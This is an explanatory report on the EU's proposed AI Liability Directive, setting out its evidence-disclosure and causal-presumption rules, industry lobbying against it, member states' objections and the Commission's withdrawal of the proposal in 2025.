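# Industry Lobbying Against the EU AI Liability Directive and the Directive's Withdrawal

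## What would the AI Liability Directive have changed for someone harmed by AI?

The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was a proposed European Union law on lawsuits over damage involving artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, put it forward on 28 September 2022. It would have made it easier for injured people to get evidence from the companies behind an AI system and to prove that a company's breach of duty had led to their harm. Trade associations, many national governments and part of the European Parliament opposed it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October.

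A directive starts as a Commission proposal. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, where national governments negotiate, can each amend the text, and both must adopt the same version. Every member state must then write the rules into its own law, for which the AILD proposal allowed two years. The Commission can withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted. The AILD never got past committee work in the Parliament and preliminary talks in the Council, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's running record of the file. The Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI) was in charge, and the German MEP Axel Voss led the work on the proposal as rapporteur.

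The EU did pass two related laws. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets safety duties for AI systems, enforced by fines, but gives injured people no general right to compensation. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment tools. The Product Liability Directive (PLD) makes producers pay for damage from defective products. Its 2024 revision extended it to software, as LexBlog reported, but it still does not cover harms such as discrimination.

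### The problem of proof

Most claims for compensation outside a contract rest on national rules of fault-based liability. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explained that a claimant usually has to prove damage, fault by the defendant and a causal link between the two. Fault means an intentional or negligent breach of a duty. Because the claimant bears the burden of proof, the claim fails if the court is unconvinced on any of these points. A few member states presume fault once the claimant has proved damage and causation. For some dangerous activities, national laws impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The victim of a car accident, for example, may have a claim against the car's owner even if the owner was careful.

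AI adds a step to the chain of causation that a claimant must prove. A company makes a mistake, the AI system produces an output (or fails to produce one), and someone is injured as a result. The claimant must connect the mistake to what the system did or failed to do, which may require explaining what happened inside a system that nobody can easily interpret. Many people may also have helped design, train and run the system, making it unclear whom to sue.

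The European Commission thought this difficulty arose with systems developed through machine learning that act with some autonomy in unpredictable surroundings, such as delivery robots. A program that follows fixed if-then rules leaves a victim no worse off than other software does. The Commission also acknowledged in its assessment that no court cases of this type existed yet, because most such systems had not reached the market. It was therefore forecasting a problem, though reasonably, and nobody could point to victims whom the courts had already turned away.

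### A milder plan than the Parliament's

MEPs had asked for much stronger rules. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution that Voss drafted, called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, meaning those who control the risk of running a system and benefit from its operation. These operators would be liable even if they had been careful. They would have to carry insurance, and would owe up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage or for serious immaterial harm that caused economic loss. For all other AI, courts would presume that the operator was at fault unless it proved its diligence. MEPs adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, also titled *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).

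The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) dealt only with evidence and proof in its first stage and left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. That review was due within five years after the deadline for national implementation, which could mean seven years after the directive entered into force. The Commission said it was waiting because national traditions of liability law differed and the AI products that might endanger the public at large were not yet widely on sale.

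The choice also followed the position businesses had taken in the public consultation, which drew 233 responses between October 2021 and January 2022. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both easing the burden of proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate. Businesses, particularly small and medium-sized firms, were more favourable to easing the burden of proof, but they warned against shifting it entirely. The European Commission therefore chose rebuttable presumptions, which it called the "least interventionist tool". Under a rebuttable presumption, the court treats a fact as true once specified conditions are met, unless the other side disproves it.

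The Commission presented the directive as good for industry as well as for victims. It cited a 2020 survey in which liability ranked as the most relevant external obstacle, at 43%, for companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so. This is weaker support than it seems, because firms may worry about liability for different reasons. Common EU rules would help a firm that cannot tell which rules a foreign court will apply, but a law that helps claimants win would hardly reassure a firm that worries about having to pay damages.

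The economic forecast was also uncertain. The Commission expected the directive to add between about €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, when national courts would at best have just begun to apply it. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) put the cost at €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year in extra liability insurance premiums across the EU. It also acknowledged that the assessment was mainly qualitative, because most of the products were not yet on sale and there was too little data to quantify the effects. The proposal's explanatory text mentioned a positive opinion "with comments" from the Commission's internal quality reviewers, but the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) was marked "positive with reservations". In a later study for the Parliament, Hacker (2024) criticised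 the Commission for an incomplete review of the policy options and an abridged cost-benefit analysis, especially of strict liability.

### Article 3: getting hold of the evidence

The AI Act requires companies to document high-risk systems and keep logs, but it gives an injured person no right to see these records. Article 3 of the AILD would have allowed courts to order their disclosure, for high-risk systems only.

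Under the directive, claimants who had already sued could have asked a court to order the disclosure of documents or data. So could potential claimants, who were still considering a suit and perhaps did not yet know whom to sue, but they would first have had to ask the company directly and be refused. The request could have gone to the system's provider, which develops it or markets it under its own name, to anyone with a provider's duties under the AI Act, or to the deployer, which uses the system professionally (the 2022 text says "user").

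The potential claimant would then have had to give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. This is a lower bar than proof, but it still requires some evidence from a person who is in court because someone else holds the evidence. How useful the article was would have depended on how strictly judges read "plausible". During a lawsuit, the court could also have ordered that evidence be preserved. It could have sought evidence from a company that was not a defendant only after the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

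If a request for disclosure succeeded, courts would have had to limit it to what was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set relevant to the alleged breach. They would also have had to consider the protection of trade secrets and confidential information, and could have restricted access to documents and hearings to a small number of people. The company would have had a legal right to challenge the order.

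If a defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could have tried to rebut this. The presumption would have applied only to a defendant in an actual claim for damages. A company that refused the informal request before any court was involved would not have faced the presumption, and neither would a third party that held the records. If a third party defied an order, or a company defied one before any lawsuit, the injured person would have had only the ordinary means of enforcing court orders.

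### Article 4: presuming the link between fault and output

Article 4 covered AI of every risk class. The court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one, if three conditions were met:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
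- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that this fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

So the presumption filled one gap in the chain and left the rest of the claimant's work in place.

| Step in the claim | Usual national fault rules | With the AILD |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant suffered damage | Claimant proves it | Claimant proves it |
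| The defendant breached a duty | Claimant proves it | Claimant proves it, unless the defendant defied a disclosure order |
| The breach led to the AI output | Claimant proves it | Court presumes it if the conditions hold; defendant may rebut |
| The output caused the damage | Claimant proves it | Claimant proves it |

A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system would have had to show a breach of one of five sets of AI Act requirements: training data quality; transparency; human oversight; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; or prompt correction or recall of a system that broke the rules. The court would also have had to take the provider's risk management into account. A claimant suing a deployer of a high-risk system could have shown that it failed to follow the instructions for use, including those on monitoring or suspending the system, or that it fed the system data irrelevant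 to its purpose. Breaches of other duties in EU or national law could also have counted against deployers.

Several exceptions narrowed the presumption further. In high-risk cases, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link without it. The Commission hoped this exception would reward companies for good records and prompt disclosure. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Private individuals who used a product as intended were exempt unless they had materially interfered with its operation or had failed to set operating conditions that they were required and able to set.

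The proposal also did not cover cases in which AI only advised a human. If a doctor considers a program's suggestion and then prescribes the wrong drug, the harm traces back to the doctor's decision, and the Commission considered that no harder to prove than any other medical error. The directive left it to national law to define fault and causation and to decide which kinds of damage deserve compensation, and member states could keep rules more generous to claimants.

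*The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) called the Commission's plans for the AILD and the PLD "half-hearted" because compensation would rest mainly on disclosure and a set of narrowly defined presumptions. The description seems fair for the AILD, because a person who could not establish a breach of duty would have gained nothing from Article 4, however opaque the system was.

### A worked example: the robot outside its area

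The following case is constructed. It builds on recitals 22 and 25, two passages in the proposal's preamble that illustrate when the presumption applies.

A courier company runs a delivery robot. The provider's instructions, written to keep people safe, confine it to a pedestrian zone. To save time the company sends the robot across an adjoining road, where it steers into a pedestrian and breaks the pedestrian's leg. Suppose that the robot is a high-risk system under the AI Act. (The proposal does not classify delivery robots, so this is an assumption.)

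The pedestrian asks the company for the robot's logs, and the company refuses. The pedestrian then goes to court with a medical report, a witness who saw where the collision happened, and a copy of the instructions. This evidence should make a claim plausible. The court orders the company to produce the position data and route settings for that afternoon, but not the navigation software's source code. If the company is by then a defendant and still withholds the logs, the court presumes that it did not follow the instructions.

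With or without the logs, the pedestrian still has to prove the broken leg, its cost, and that the robot's movement caused the injury. The witness can support the last point. The fault is the breach of the instructions. The duty to follow them is the right type because they were meant to prevent physical injury. Because the collision happened outside the permitted area, the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced what the robot did. Recital 25 gives a nearly identical example.

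The court now presumes that sending the robot out of its zone caused the wrong turn. Without the directive, the pedestrian might have needed an expert to reconstruct why the navigation software steered as it did on a street it was never meant to handle.

The company could still rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. EUbusiness' *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a reprint of the Commission's guide, gives the example of proving that something else caused it. The company might show that a stranger had hacked the robot and steered it remotely, or that a faulty update had left the robot unable to detect pedestrians both inside and outside the zone. The second defence is weaker, because the robot would not have been on the road if the company had followed the instructions. Because the directive left each country's definition of causation unchanged, courts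 in different countries could have reached different answers.

If the robot were not high-risk, Article 3 would not apply, and the pedestrian would have to rely on whatever disclosure national law offered. The judge could still presume the causal link, but only after finding it excessively difficult for the pedestrian to prove.

Suppose the company instead keeps the robot inside its zone but has failed to register it with an authority or file a required document, and the robot injures someone there. This breach would trigger no presumption, because a filing duty does not directly protect pedestrians from injury and the missing paperwork is not reasonably likely to have affected the robot's steering. The injured person would have to find another fault or prove the whole chain of causation without the presumption.

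Under the Parliament's 2020 plan, if the robot had been on the list of high-risk systems, the pedestrian would only have had to show that it caused the injury. The company would then have owed compensation up to the cap, regardless of where it had sent the robot or what it had filed.

### The 2024 update

Work on the AILD paused while the Parliament and the Council negotiated the AI Act, from which the proposal borrowed its definitions and many of its duties. On 24 July 2024 the Commission's staff sent national delegations a text revised to match the final Act (European Commission, *AI Liability Directive*, 2024). *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* (Inside Privacy) attributes the amendments to the Act's new numbering.

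The later text mostly replaced "user" with "deployer" and updated the cross-references to the new article numbers, but it also slightly changed the list of deployers' faults. A deployer would also have been at fault for using input data that was not "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, whereas the 2022 text had required only that the data be relevant. The later text also listed separately the duty to monitor a system and, where appropriate, suspend its use, which the 2022 text had included in the point on instructions.

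The revision did not change the disclosure procedure, the three conditions for the presumption, its exceptions or the five-year review. It also added nothing on general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots, although the final AI Act had introduced rules for them. Two months later, Hacker recommended that the directive cover general-purpose systems too.

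## What did industry groups object to, and do the objections hold?

Several business groups asked for amendments to the AILD in 2022 and 2023. The July 2024 revision aligned the directive with the AI Act, as industry had wanted, but made few of the other changes it sought. In January 2025 a coalition of twelve associations asked for the directive's withdrawal instead.

### From amendments to withdrawal

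Some groups never wanted a law on AI liability. AmCham EU, the association of American companies in Europe, told the Commission in its consultation response, *Civil liability* (2022), that it saw no need for the EU to act. CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications firms, said in its response to the same consultation that existing law already protected people well.

When the proposal appeared on 28 September 2022, CCIA Europe directed most of its criticism at the Product Liability Directive (PLD). Its *Product and AI Liability* (2022) commended the Commission for taking the AI Act into account. BSA (2022), a software industry association, welcomed the effort to harmonise the rules. But *New liability rules* (2022), published two days after the proposal by DigitalEurope, another technology association, saw too little evidence for obligations specific to AI and called for "only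 very minimal updates" to existing law.

Industry groups published their detailed papers in 2023. In *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), Eurochambres, which represents Europe's chambers of commerce, welcomed harmonisation and a separate directive for AI but wanted legislators to "clarify, specify and limit" the main provisions. BusinessEurope, which represents 40 national industry federations, supported a fault-based regime. Its *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023) proposed confining the causal presumption to high-risk systems, tightening disclosure and bringing the first review forward to three years. Livraghi's *Orgalim comments on the Legislative Proposal for a Directive on AI liability* presented recommendations on the text by Orgalim, the technology industries' federation.

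By November 2024 DigitalEurope wanted the proposal dropped. Its director-general said in *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) that "the easiest burden to remove is one yet to be put in place". On 17 January 2025 eight digital associations complained to the Commission about the burden of implementing the AI Act. They added that the AI Liability Directive would bring another layer of regulation "that may not be necessary", Stieffatre reports in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*.

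Twelve industry groups then jointly called for withdrawal on 29 January, in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). The signatories included AmCham EU, CCIA Europe, BSA, Orgalim and associations of drug and medical device makers, but not DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope or Eurochambres. CCIA Europe, BSA and Orgalim had clearly hardened their positions since 2022, while AmCham EU had doubted the need for any such law from the start.

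The arguments had also changed since 2023. The joint statement dealt mainly with overlap and cost, and did not object to the AILD's presumptions or disclosure orders, which had taken up most of the 2023 papers. AmCham EU and CCIA Europe published papers on the PLD during 2023, but no separate position paper on the AILD by either group has been found from the period between the proposal and the joint statement.

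### "Guilty until proven innocent"

BusinessEurope argued that the burden-of-proof rules in the AILD and the PLD made defendants "guilty until proven innocent". Ibec (2023), an Irish business group, called the AILD's presumption "a de facto reversal of the burden of proof". Both groups thought defendants would have to "prove a negative".

The draft directive does not support the slogan. The court would have presumed only the link between the breach and the AI system's output, and the claimant would still have had to prove everything else unless the defendant defied a disclosure order. BusinessEurope also asked that a breach of the AI Act count only if it was relevant to the damage. The draft already required something close to this, because the breached duty had to be directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.

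The complaint about proving a negative is stronger. Once the conditions were met, the burden of proof on that one link would have moved to the defendant, and a company may be no better able than its victim to explain why an opaque system produced a particular output. Ibec added that a firm might fail to hand over data because it could not access them. Still, the company will usually know more about the system than an outsider. If nobody can explain the output, one side has to lose, and it seems reasonable for the loser to be the side that broke a safety duty.

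The Commission did state that there would be "no reversal of the burden of proof", but the passage BusinessEurope quoted comes from the explanatory text of the PLD proposal. AmCham EU's *Statement on the Product Liability Directive* (2023) called a potential reversal "radical and unwarranted" and warned of American-style class actions, but it too was about the PLD and did not mention the AILD.

The objection fits the PLD better than the AILD. ITI (2022), a global technology association that later signed the joint statement, pointed out that the draft PLD let courts presume a defect, the causal link, or both when technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. The final PLD kept a presumption of this kind, and the AILD's was narrower.

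### Fishing expeditions and trade secrets

Article 3 would have let people seek evidence before suing. BusinessEurope feared "fishing expeditions", in which competitors would pose as potential claimants to obtain valuable information and litigation funders would gather material for mass claims. Eurochambres worried that orders against companies that were not defendants could become a "bottomless pit". It also wanted protection for details of security and access controls, which may not be trade secrets but would help an attacker.

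To get a company's files, a rival would have needed a plausible claim of its own, and a judge who applied the limits in Article 3 would have rejected most speculative requests.

Eurochambres was right, though, that much depended on undefined words such as "plausible" and "relevant", which courts in different countries could read differently. It also correctly noted that the draft did not expressly apply the plausibility test to people who had already sued, and that it set no period after which a company's silence would count as a refusal.

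The objection that Article 3 conflicts with national procedure is harder to dismiss. According to Eurochambres, the vast majority of national systems have no pre-litigation phase of this kind. BusinessEurope gave Belgium as an example, and Belgium's government agreed. Its delegation wrote in comments published by the Council of the EU (2024) that Article 3 "in its present form would be an issue for Belgium".

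Most of the other problems could have been solved by redrafting, and the business groups proposed several solutions. Ibec wanted potential claimants to show a connection with the developer or its system, for example by proving that they had bought or used it. That would have excluded many rivals, but if courts had treated the example as the test, it would also have excluded a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot they had neither bought nor used. Ibec and BusinessEurope both proposed limiting disclosure to the records that the AI Act and related product laws already require. Companies would then have known what they might have to produce, but an injured person could not have obtained other evidence, such as internal emails about a known fault.

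### Does the Product Liability Directive already cover AI?

DigitalEurope argued in 2024 that the AILD was "simply not needed" now that the PLD covered software, including AI. The January 2025 signatories thought the EU should at least implement the PLD and test it in practice before considering anything further. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the PLD into national law. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date, so courts will need years to build up experience with them.

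Several of these groups had opposed extending the PLD to software, the change they now relied on. CCIA Europe had called it wrong to treat software as a tangible product, and AmCham EU and ITI had opposed covering standalone software. It was not dishonest to cite the extension after opposing it, and whether their objection holds depends on how much of the AILD's scope the PLD actually covers.

| | Revised PLD | National fault rules with the AILD |
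|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Manufacturers, including software developers; in some cases component makers, importers, distributors or online marketplaces | Anyone at fault, including providers and deployers |
| Possible claimants | Natural persons | Natural persons and businesses |
| Damage covered | Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless used only for work; loss of non-professional data | Whatever national law compensates, which may include discrimination |
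| What the claimant proves | Defect, damage and causal link, with some presumptions; no need to prove fault | Fault, damage and causal link, with a presumption for one part of the link |

The AI Liability Directive and the Product Liability Directive (PLD) do overlap when a defective AI product injures a consumer. The PLD is then the better route, because the consumer does not have to prove fault. The two directives diverge in other cases.

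If an employer uses a recruitment tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group, the PLD offers a rejected applicant no compensation, because the applicant has normally suffered no physical injury and lost no property or data. The employer is also not the tool's manufacturer. In 2022, ITI welcomed the exclusion of discrimination and privacy harms and asked legislators to state it explicitly in the PLD, arguing that other laws covered them.

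The EU's data protection law gives people a right to compensation when someone breaks its rules, and anti-discrimination law binds employers whether or not they use AI. But an argument based on those laws is different from the claim that the Product Liability Directive makes the AI Liability Directive redundant. The joint statement listed other EU laws without comparing what each would offer a victim.

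The AILD would have helped the applicant's case only modestly. It left national law to decide which types of damage deserve compensation, which the think tank cep considered appropriate in its policy brief *AI Liability*. Eurochambres therefore overstated the proposal's scope when it claimed that it extended liability to "a vast array of fundamental rights". The applicant would also first have had to suspect that the tool had harmed them. *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)* (Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues, 2023) argued that the proposal prioritized disclosure over helping people learn that an algorithm had harmed them.

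The PLD has a second gap, which concerns claims against deployers. The courier company in the earlier example did not make its delivery robot, and the robot may not have been defective. Unless the company counts as a manufacturer for some other reason, such as having substantially modified the robot, the injured pedestrian has no PLD claim against it and must rely on national fault rules, without the AILD's presumption.

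Businesses harmed by AI cannot use the PLD either. Eurochambres, one of Europe's largest business organisations, pointed this out in 2023 and concluded that a separate law on AI liability made sense. This answered the overlap argument almost two years before the joint statement.

### Had anyone shown a legal gap?

DigitalEurope observed in 2022 that there were "very few AI lawsuits", and BusinessEurope quoted the Commission's admission that no relevant court cases existed yet. Industry was right about the facts, but the absence of cases does not show whether existing law was adequate. There could be few lawsuits because the law worked well or because, as supporters of the AILD can argue, people who cannot prove a claim tend not to bring one.

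The Commission and BusinessEurope both cited a 2018 official evaluation of the old PLD, but its data cover ordinary products from 2000 to 2016 and reveal little about systems built with modern machine learning. The Commission's consultation questionnaire, reproduced in AmCham EU's response, cited the finding that difficulties in proving a defect and causation accounted for 53% of rejected claims. BusinessEurope used the evaluation to argue that about 60% of claims succeeded and that problems with evidence arose mainly in the pharmaceutical and medical sector.

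In a footnote to the joint statement, the signatories wrote that the European Parliament's research service had "confirmed" the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap in its initial appraisal of the Commission's impact assessment. The only finding they then reported was that the assessment lacked clarity on how the AILD would interact with other initiatives, such as the PLD. That finding is a good reason to ask for a better assessment, but it does not show that existing law leaves no gap.

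A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) reported that stakeholders and academics questioned the AILD's effect on innovation and whether the proposed regime was adequate and effective. Doubts about adequacy and effectiveness can come from people who want a stronger law.

The Parliament then obtained the better assessment. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, agreed that the Commission's preparatory work was poor but drew a very different conclusion. Hacker wanted to widen the AILD to cover software and "high-impact" AI systems, explored a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and recommended eventually turning the directive into a regulation on software liability. LexBlog summarised the study as finding that the AILD was still needed because the PLD did not adequately cover the range of damage that AI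 could cause. The study came out in September 2024, four months before the joint statement, whose signatories did not mention it.

A second study for the Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), appeared in July 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal. Bertolini favoured strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim, and found both the PLD and the AILD insufficient for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. One criticism, DDG reported, was that the PLD keeps the "development-risk defence", which frees producers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

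Both outside experts thought the PLD left a gap, though neither could point to a body of failed AI lawsuits. They disagreed about whether the AILD was worth building on. Industry was right that the evidence was thin, but the Parliament's research does little to support the stronger claim that existing law was sufficient.

### Contracts, investment and 27 sets of rules

The joint statement warned that the AILD could disrupt the contracts through which companies divide liability along their supply chains. AmCham EU had similarly asked the Commission in 2022 to exclude relations between businesses from any new rules.

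The AILD covered only claims outside contract. A deployer and its supplier could still have agreed on who would ultimately bear the cost of a claim, though their agreement could not bind an injured third party. If more claims succeeded, suppliers would probably charge more for taking on the risk. In some countries, a business customer might also have sued its supplier outside the contract. These are real costs, but "disrupting" seems a strong word for them. Eurochambres welcomed the help that the directive would give to businesses harmed by someone else's AI.

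The signatories also expected the AILD to discourage investment, but did not estimate by how much. BusinessEurope had cited compliance costs of roughly 17% of AI investment, plus 13.5% for conformity assessments. Those figures concern high-risk systems under the AI Act, whose requirements exist with or without the AILD. A more relevant figure in its paper was that a third of small and medium-sized firms had no liability insurance and would have to pay claims themselves. The Commission's low estimate of extra insurance premiums does not reflect what an uninsured firm would pay if it lost a large case.

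These costs have to be weighed against the expense of dealing with 27 national regimes. Recital 6 of the proposed *EU AI Liability Directive* predicted that, without EU action, at least some member states would adapt their liability rules to AI separately, and that smaller firms would suffer most from the differences. BusinessEurope did not want companies to face different liability for the same AI system in different countries. Even AmCham EU accepted in 2022 that incompatible national laws could justify EU rules, although it saw no sign of them at the time. The 2025 signatories, by contrast, cited the many national liability frameworks that already cover AI as a reason not to add another law.

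It is uncertain how far the AILD would have reduced these differences, because it set only a minimum standard and left countries free to go further. BusinessEurope wanted to remove that freedom, noting that 70% of business respondents to the consultation had opposed minimum harmonisation. Ziosi and colleagues thought the proposal would reduce fragmentation but leave legal uncertainty. Hacker and Bertolini both wanted more uniform rules than the AILD offered.

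The Commission based its forecast of economic gains on little data, and the signatories supplied none. BusinessEurope had asked for full harmonisation, which only an EU law could provide. Withdrawing the AILD left companies with the national differences that BusinessEurope had warned about in 2023.

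## Why did the Commission withdraw the proposal?

The Commission's official reason was that there was "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal. Many governments disliked it, and several had objected months before the industry coalition called for its withdrawal. But those objections were already old when the Commission acted, and the Parliament had just resumed work on the proposal. The most likely explanation is that weak support in the Council made the AILD easy to drop, and that a new Commission intent on simplifying digital law chose to drop it. Critics also blamed American pressure and corporate lobbying. Either may have contributed, but the evidence for both is circumstantial.

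### Three weeks from timetable to withdrawal

Voss published a timetable for the AILD on 21 January 2025, and a six-week stakeholder consultation began on 3 February, according to Freeman, a lawyer at Covington. Voss planned to present a draft report on 4 June, followed by a committee vote in January 2026 and a vote of the full Parliament in February. According to the Parliament's running record of the file, Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing the work.

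Eight days into the consultation, on the evening of 11 February, the Commission published its 2025 work programme. The AILD was number 32 of the 37 pending proposals the Commission intended to withdraw within six months. In the programme's annexes, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing the AILD and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

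Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič, who presented the programme, said that some of the listed proposals had been stuck for many years and that the Commission seriously doubted they would progress in 2025. *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he also invited the Parliament and the Council to argue for keeping a file if they were ready to do extensive work on it. His description of long-stuck proposals fits most of the list better than it fits the AILD. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing 22 of the 37 files, 16 of which dated from 2018 or earlier. The AILD was less than two and a half years old and had been on hold for much of that time.

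The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the Official Journal published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). A spokesperson had confirmed the decision on 31 July, saying that the Commission had considered the views of MEPs and governments, some of which had resisted it (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). Five of the 37 files on the February list were missing from the final one, including a 2008 directive on equal treatment that the Commission had described in February as "blocked". The Commission could therefore have kept the AILD too.

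*Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025), published by the news site Euractiv, reported that the Commission added the AILD to the list of withdrawals only in the final version of the programme. A leaked draft makes this plausible. According to Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules*, the draft listed 28 planned withdrawals, including one on seasonal clock changes. The final list has 37 and leaves out the clock changes, so the Commission must have added at least ten files. But Agence Europe named only a few of the 28, so its report cannot confirm that the AILD was a late addition.

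A late addition to the withdrawal list would not prove that someone outside the Commission had intervened. On the same day, and in the same wording as for the AILD, the Commission also listed a regulation on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that companies need to follow a technical standard. *EU Commission withdraws SEP regulation* (Klos, 2025) reports that only days before, a Commission representative had told a conference that Poland meant to push ahead with the patents file. The Parliament had already adopted its position on that proposal, a stage the AILD never reached.

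### What governments objected to

The most detailed evidence on governments' views is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (17 October 2024), a collection of written comments from 14 of the 27 member states. Hungary, which then chaired the Council's meetings, had asked for comments on Articles 3 and 4 as talks resumed.

| Position in October 2024 | States | Main points |
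|---|---|---|
| End the talks | France | Existing law is adequate, and the text is too complex |
| Remove a central part | Sweden, Finland | Sweden: delete the presumption. Finland: no disclosure before a lawsuit |
| Doubt the need or the scope | Czechia, Denmark | Czechia: too little experience to judge. Denmark: cover high-risk systems only |
| Accept a presumption but criticise the text | Netherlands, Austria, Lithuania, Italy | Mostly simpler or clearer rules. Italy: no disguised strict liability |
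| Redesign it | Belgium | Too complicated for victims; better placed in the PLD |
| Do more for victims | Latvia, Poland | Latvia: consider strict liability. Poland: some conditions may be too hard to meet |
| Accept the presumption | Croatia | Resembles a Croatian rule on dangerous things and activities |
| No comment on the presumption | Portugal | Described existing national rules |

France supplied the most direct evidence of deadlock in a paper for the other delegations. It recalled that at a working group on 17 May 2024 most member states, including France, had expressed major reservations about continuing the negotiations, and it asked again that the negotiations not resume. This is one government's account of the meeting, but the other delegations could have contradicted it. Sweden said only that "several other Member States" had raised objections alongside it.

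Several of these governments thought their own law was already adequate. French judges can order the production of evidence before a trial and can presume a causal link. Swedish courts can order anyone who holds a relevant document to produce it. Sweden also argued that statutory rules on proof conflict with its principle that judges weigh evidence freely. Czechia worried that a new fault-based regime might overshadow national rules that do not require victims to prove fault. Under those rules, a victim of damage caused by a vehicle, for example, may not need the AILD's help.

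Other governments, unlike industry, complained that the AILD would do too little for victims. Belgium objected that the presumption covered only part of the causal link. It also wanted the directive to cover cases where a person acts on an AI system's advice, since companies could otherwise avoid the rules by having an employee rubber-stamp the output.

The Netherlands supported a rebuttable presumption in principle but feared that the proposal's version would make it harder for Dutch claimants to prove their case. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair, either because the software failed to recognise the chair or because the steering mechanism failed. The claimant would have had to prove that the software was to blame before the presumption could apply, which the Dutch government thought extremely difficult. It proposed presuming the whole link between the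 defendant's fault and the damage, and deleting two of the exceptions.

The comments support the Commission's statement that governments did not agree. They do not show that agreement was impossible, since many delegations suggested changes and only France asked to end the talks. France, Sweden, Finland, Czechia and Denmark together have less than a quarter of the EU's population, so they could not have blocked the directive on their own. However, simplifying the text was difficult. The Dutch version would have been clearer, but it would have widened the presumption, which Sweden probably would not have welcomed. The collection has no comments from thirteen governments, including Germany's and Spain's.

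There was also little enthusiasm for carrying the file through these disputes. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a general lack of interest among governments since 2022, with diplomats expressing indifference. On 18 February 2025, an official from the Commission's justice department told the Parliament's internal market committee (IMCO) that the withdrawal was mainly due to difficulties with the file.

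MEPs were divided too. When IMCO discussed the proposal on 28 January, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting its opinion, rejected the text. The German liberal Svenja Hahn called it "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic". Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal. Voss defended the directive as a way to bring 27 national liability laws together, but said he would consider dropping it if it could not add value for businesses, consumers or member states (Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). Prominent members of Voss's group, the centre-right European People's Party, also opposed it, according to Freeman.

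In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone concluded that the proposal's prospects were already poor before February. Frattone also noted that the Parliament or the Council could challenge a withdrawal in the EU's Court of Justice, which would probably uphold the withdrawal if the Commission had justified it adequately. The Commission therefore had a legal incentive to cite a lack of agreement, whatever its other reasons.

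### Simplification and competitiveness

Disagreement among governments does not explain why the Commission acted in February 2025, because it had known about their reservations since at least May 2024 and still sent them a revised text that July. Between July and February, Ursula von der Leyen began a second term as Commission President, with simpler rules and economic competitiveness among her priorities. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also published a report on Europe's competitiveness in September 2024, which business groups were quick to use. AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) cited the report in asking policymakers to focus on simplification.

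*AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, "strongly pushed" for the withdrawal. It also reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the file, who would have been its main defender within the Commission, "was not fully invested" in defending it. This is a single press report, though it was published on the evening of the decision and fits Virkkunen's later statements.

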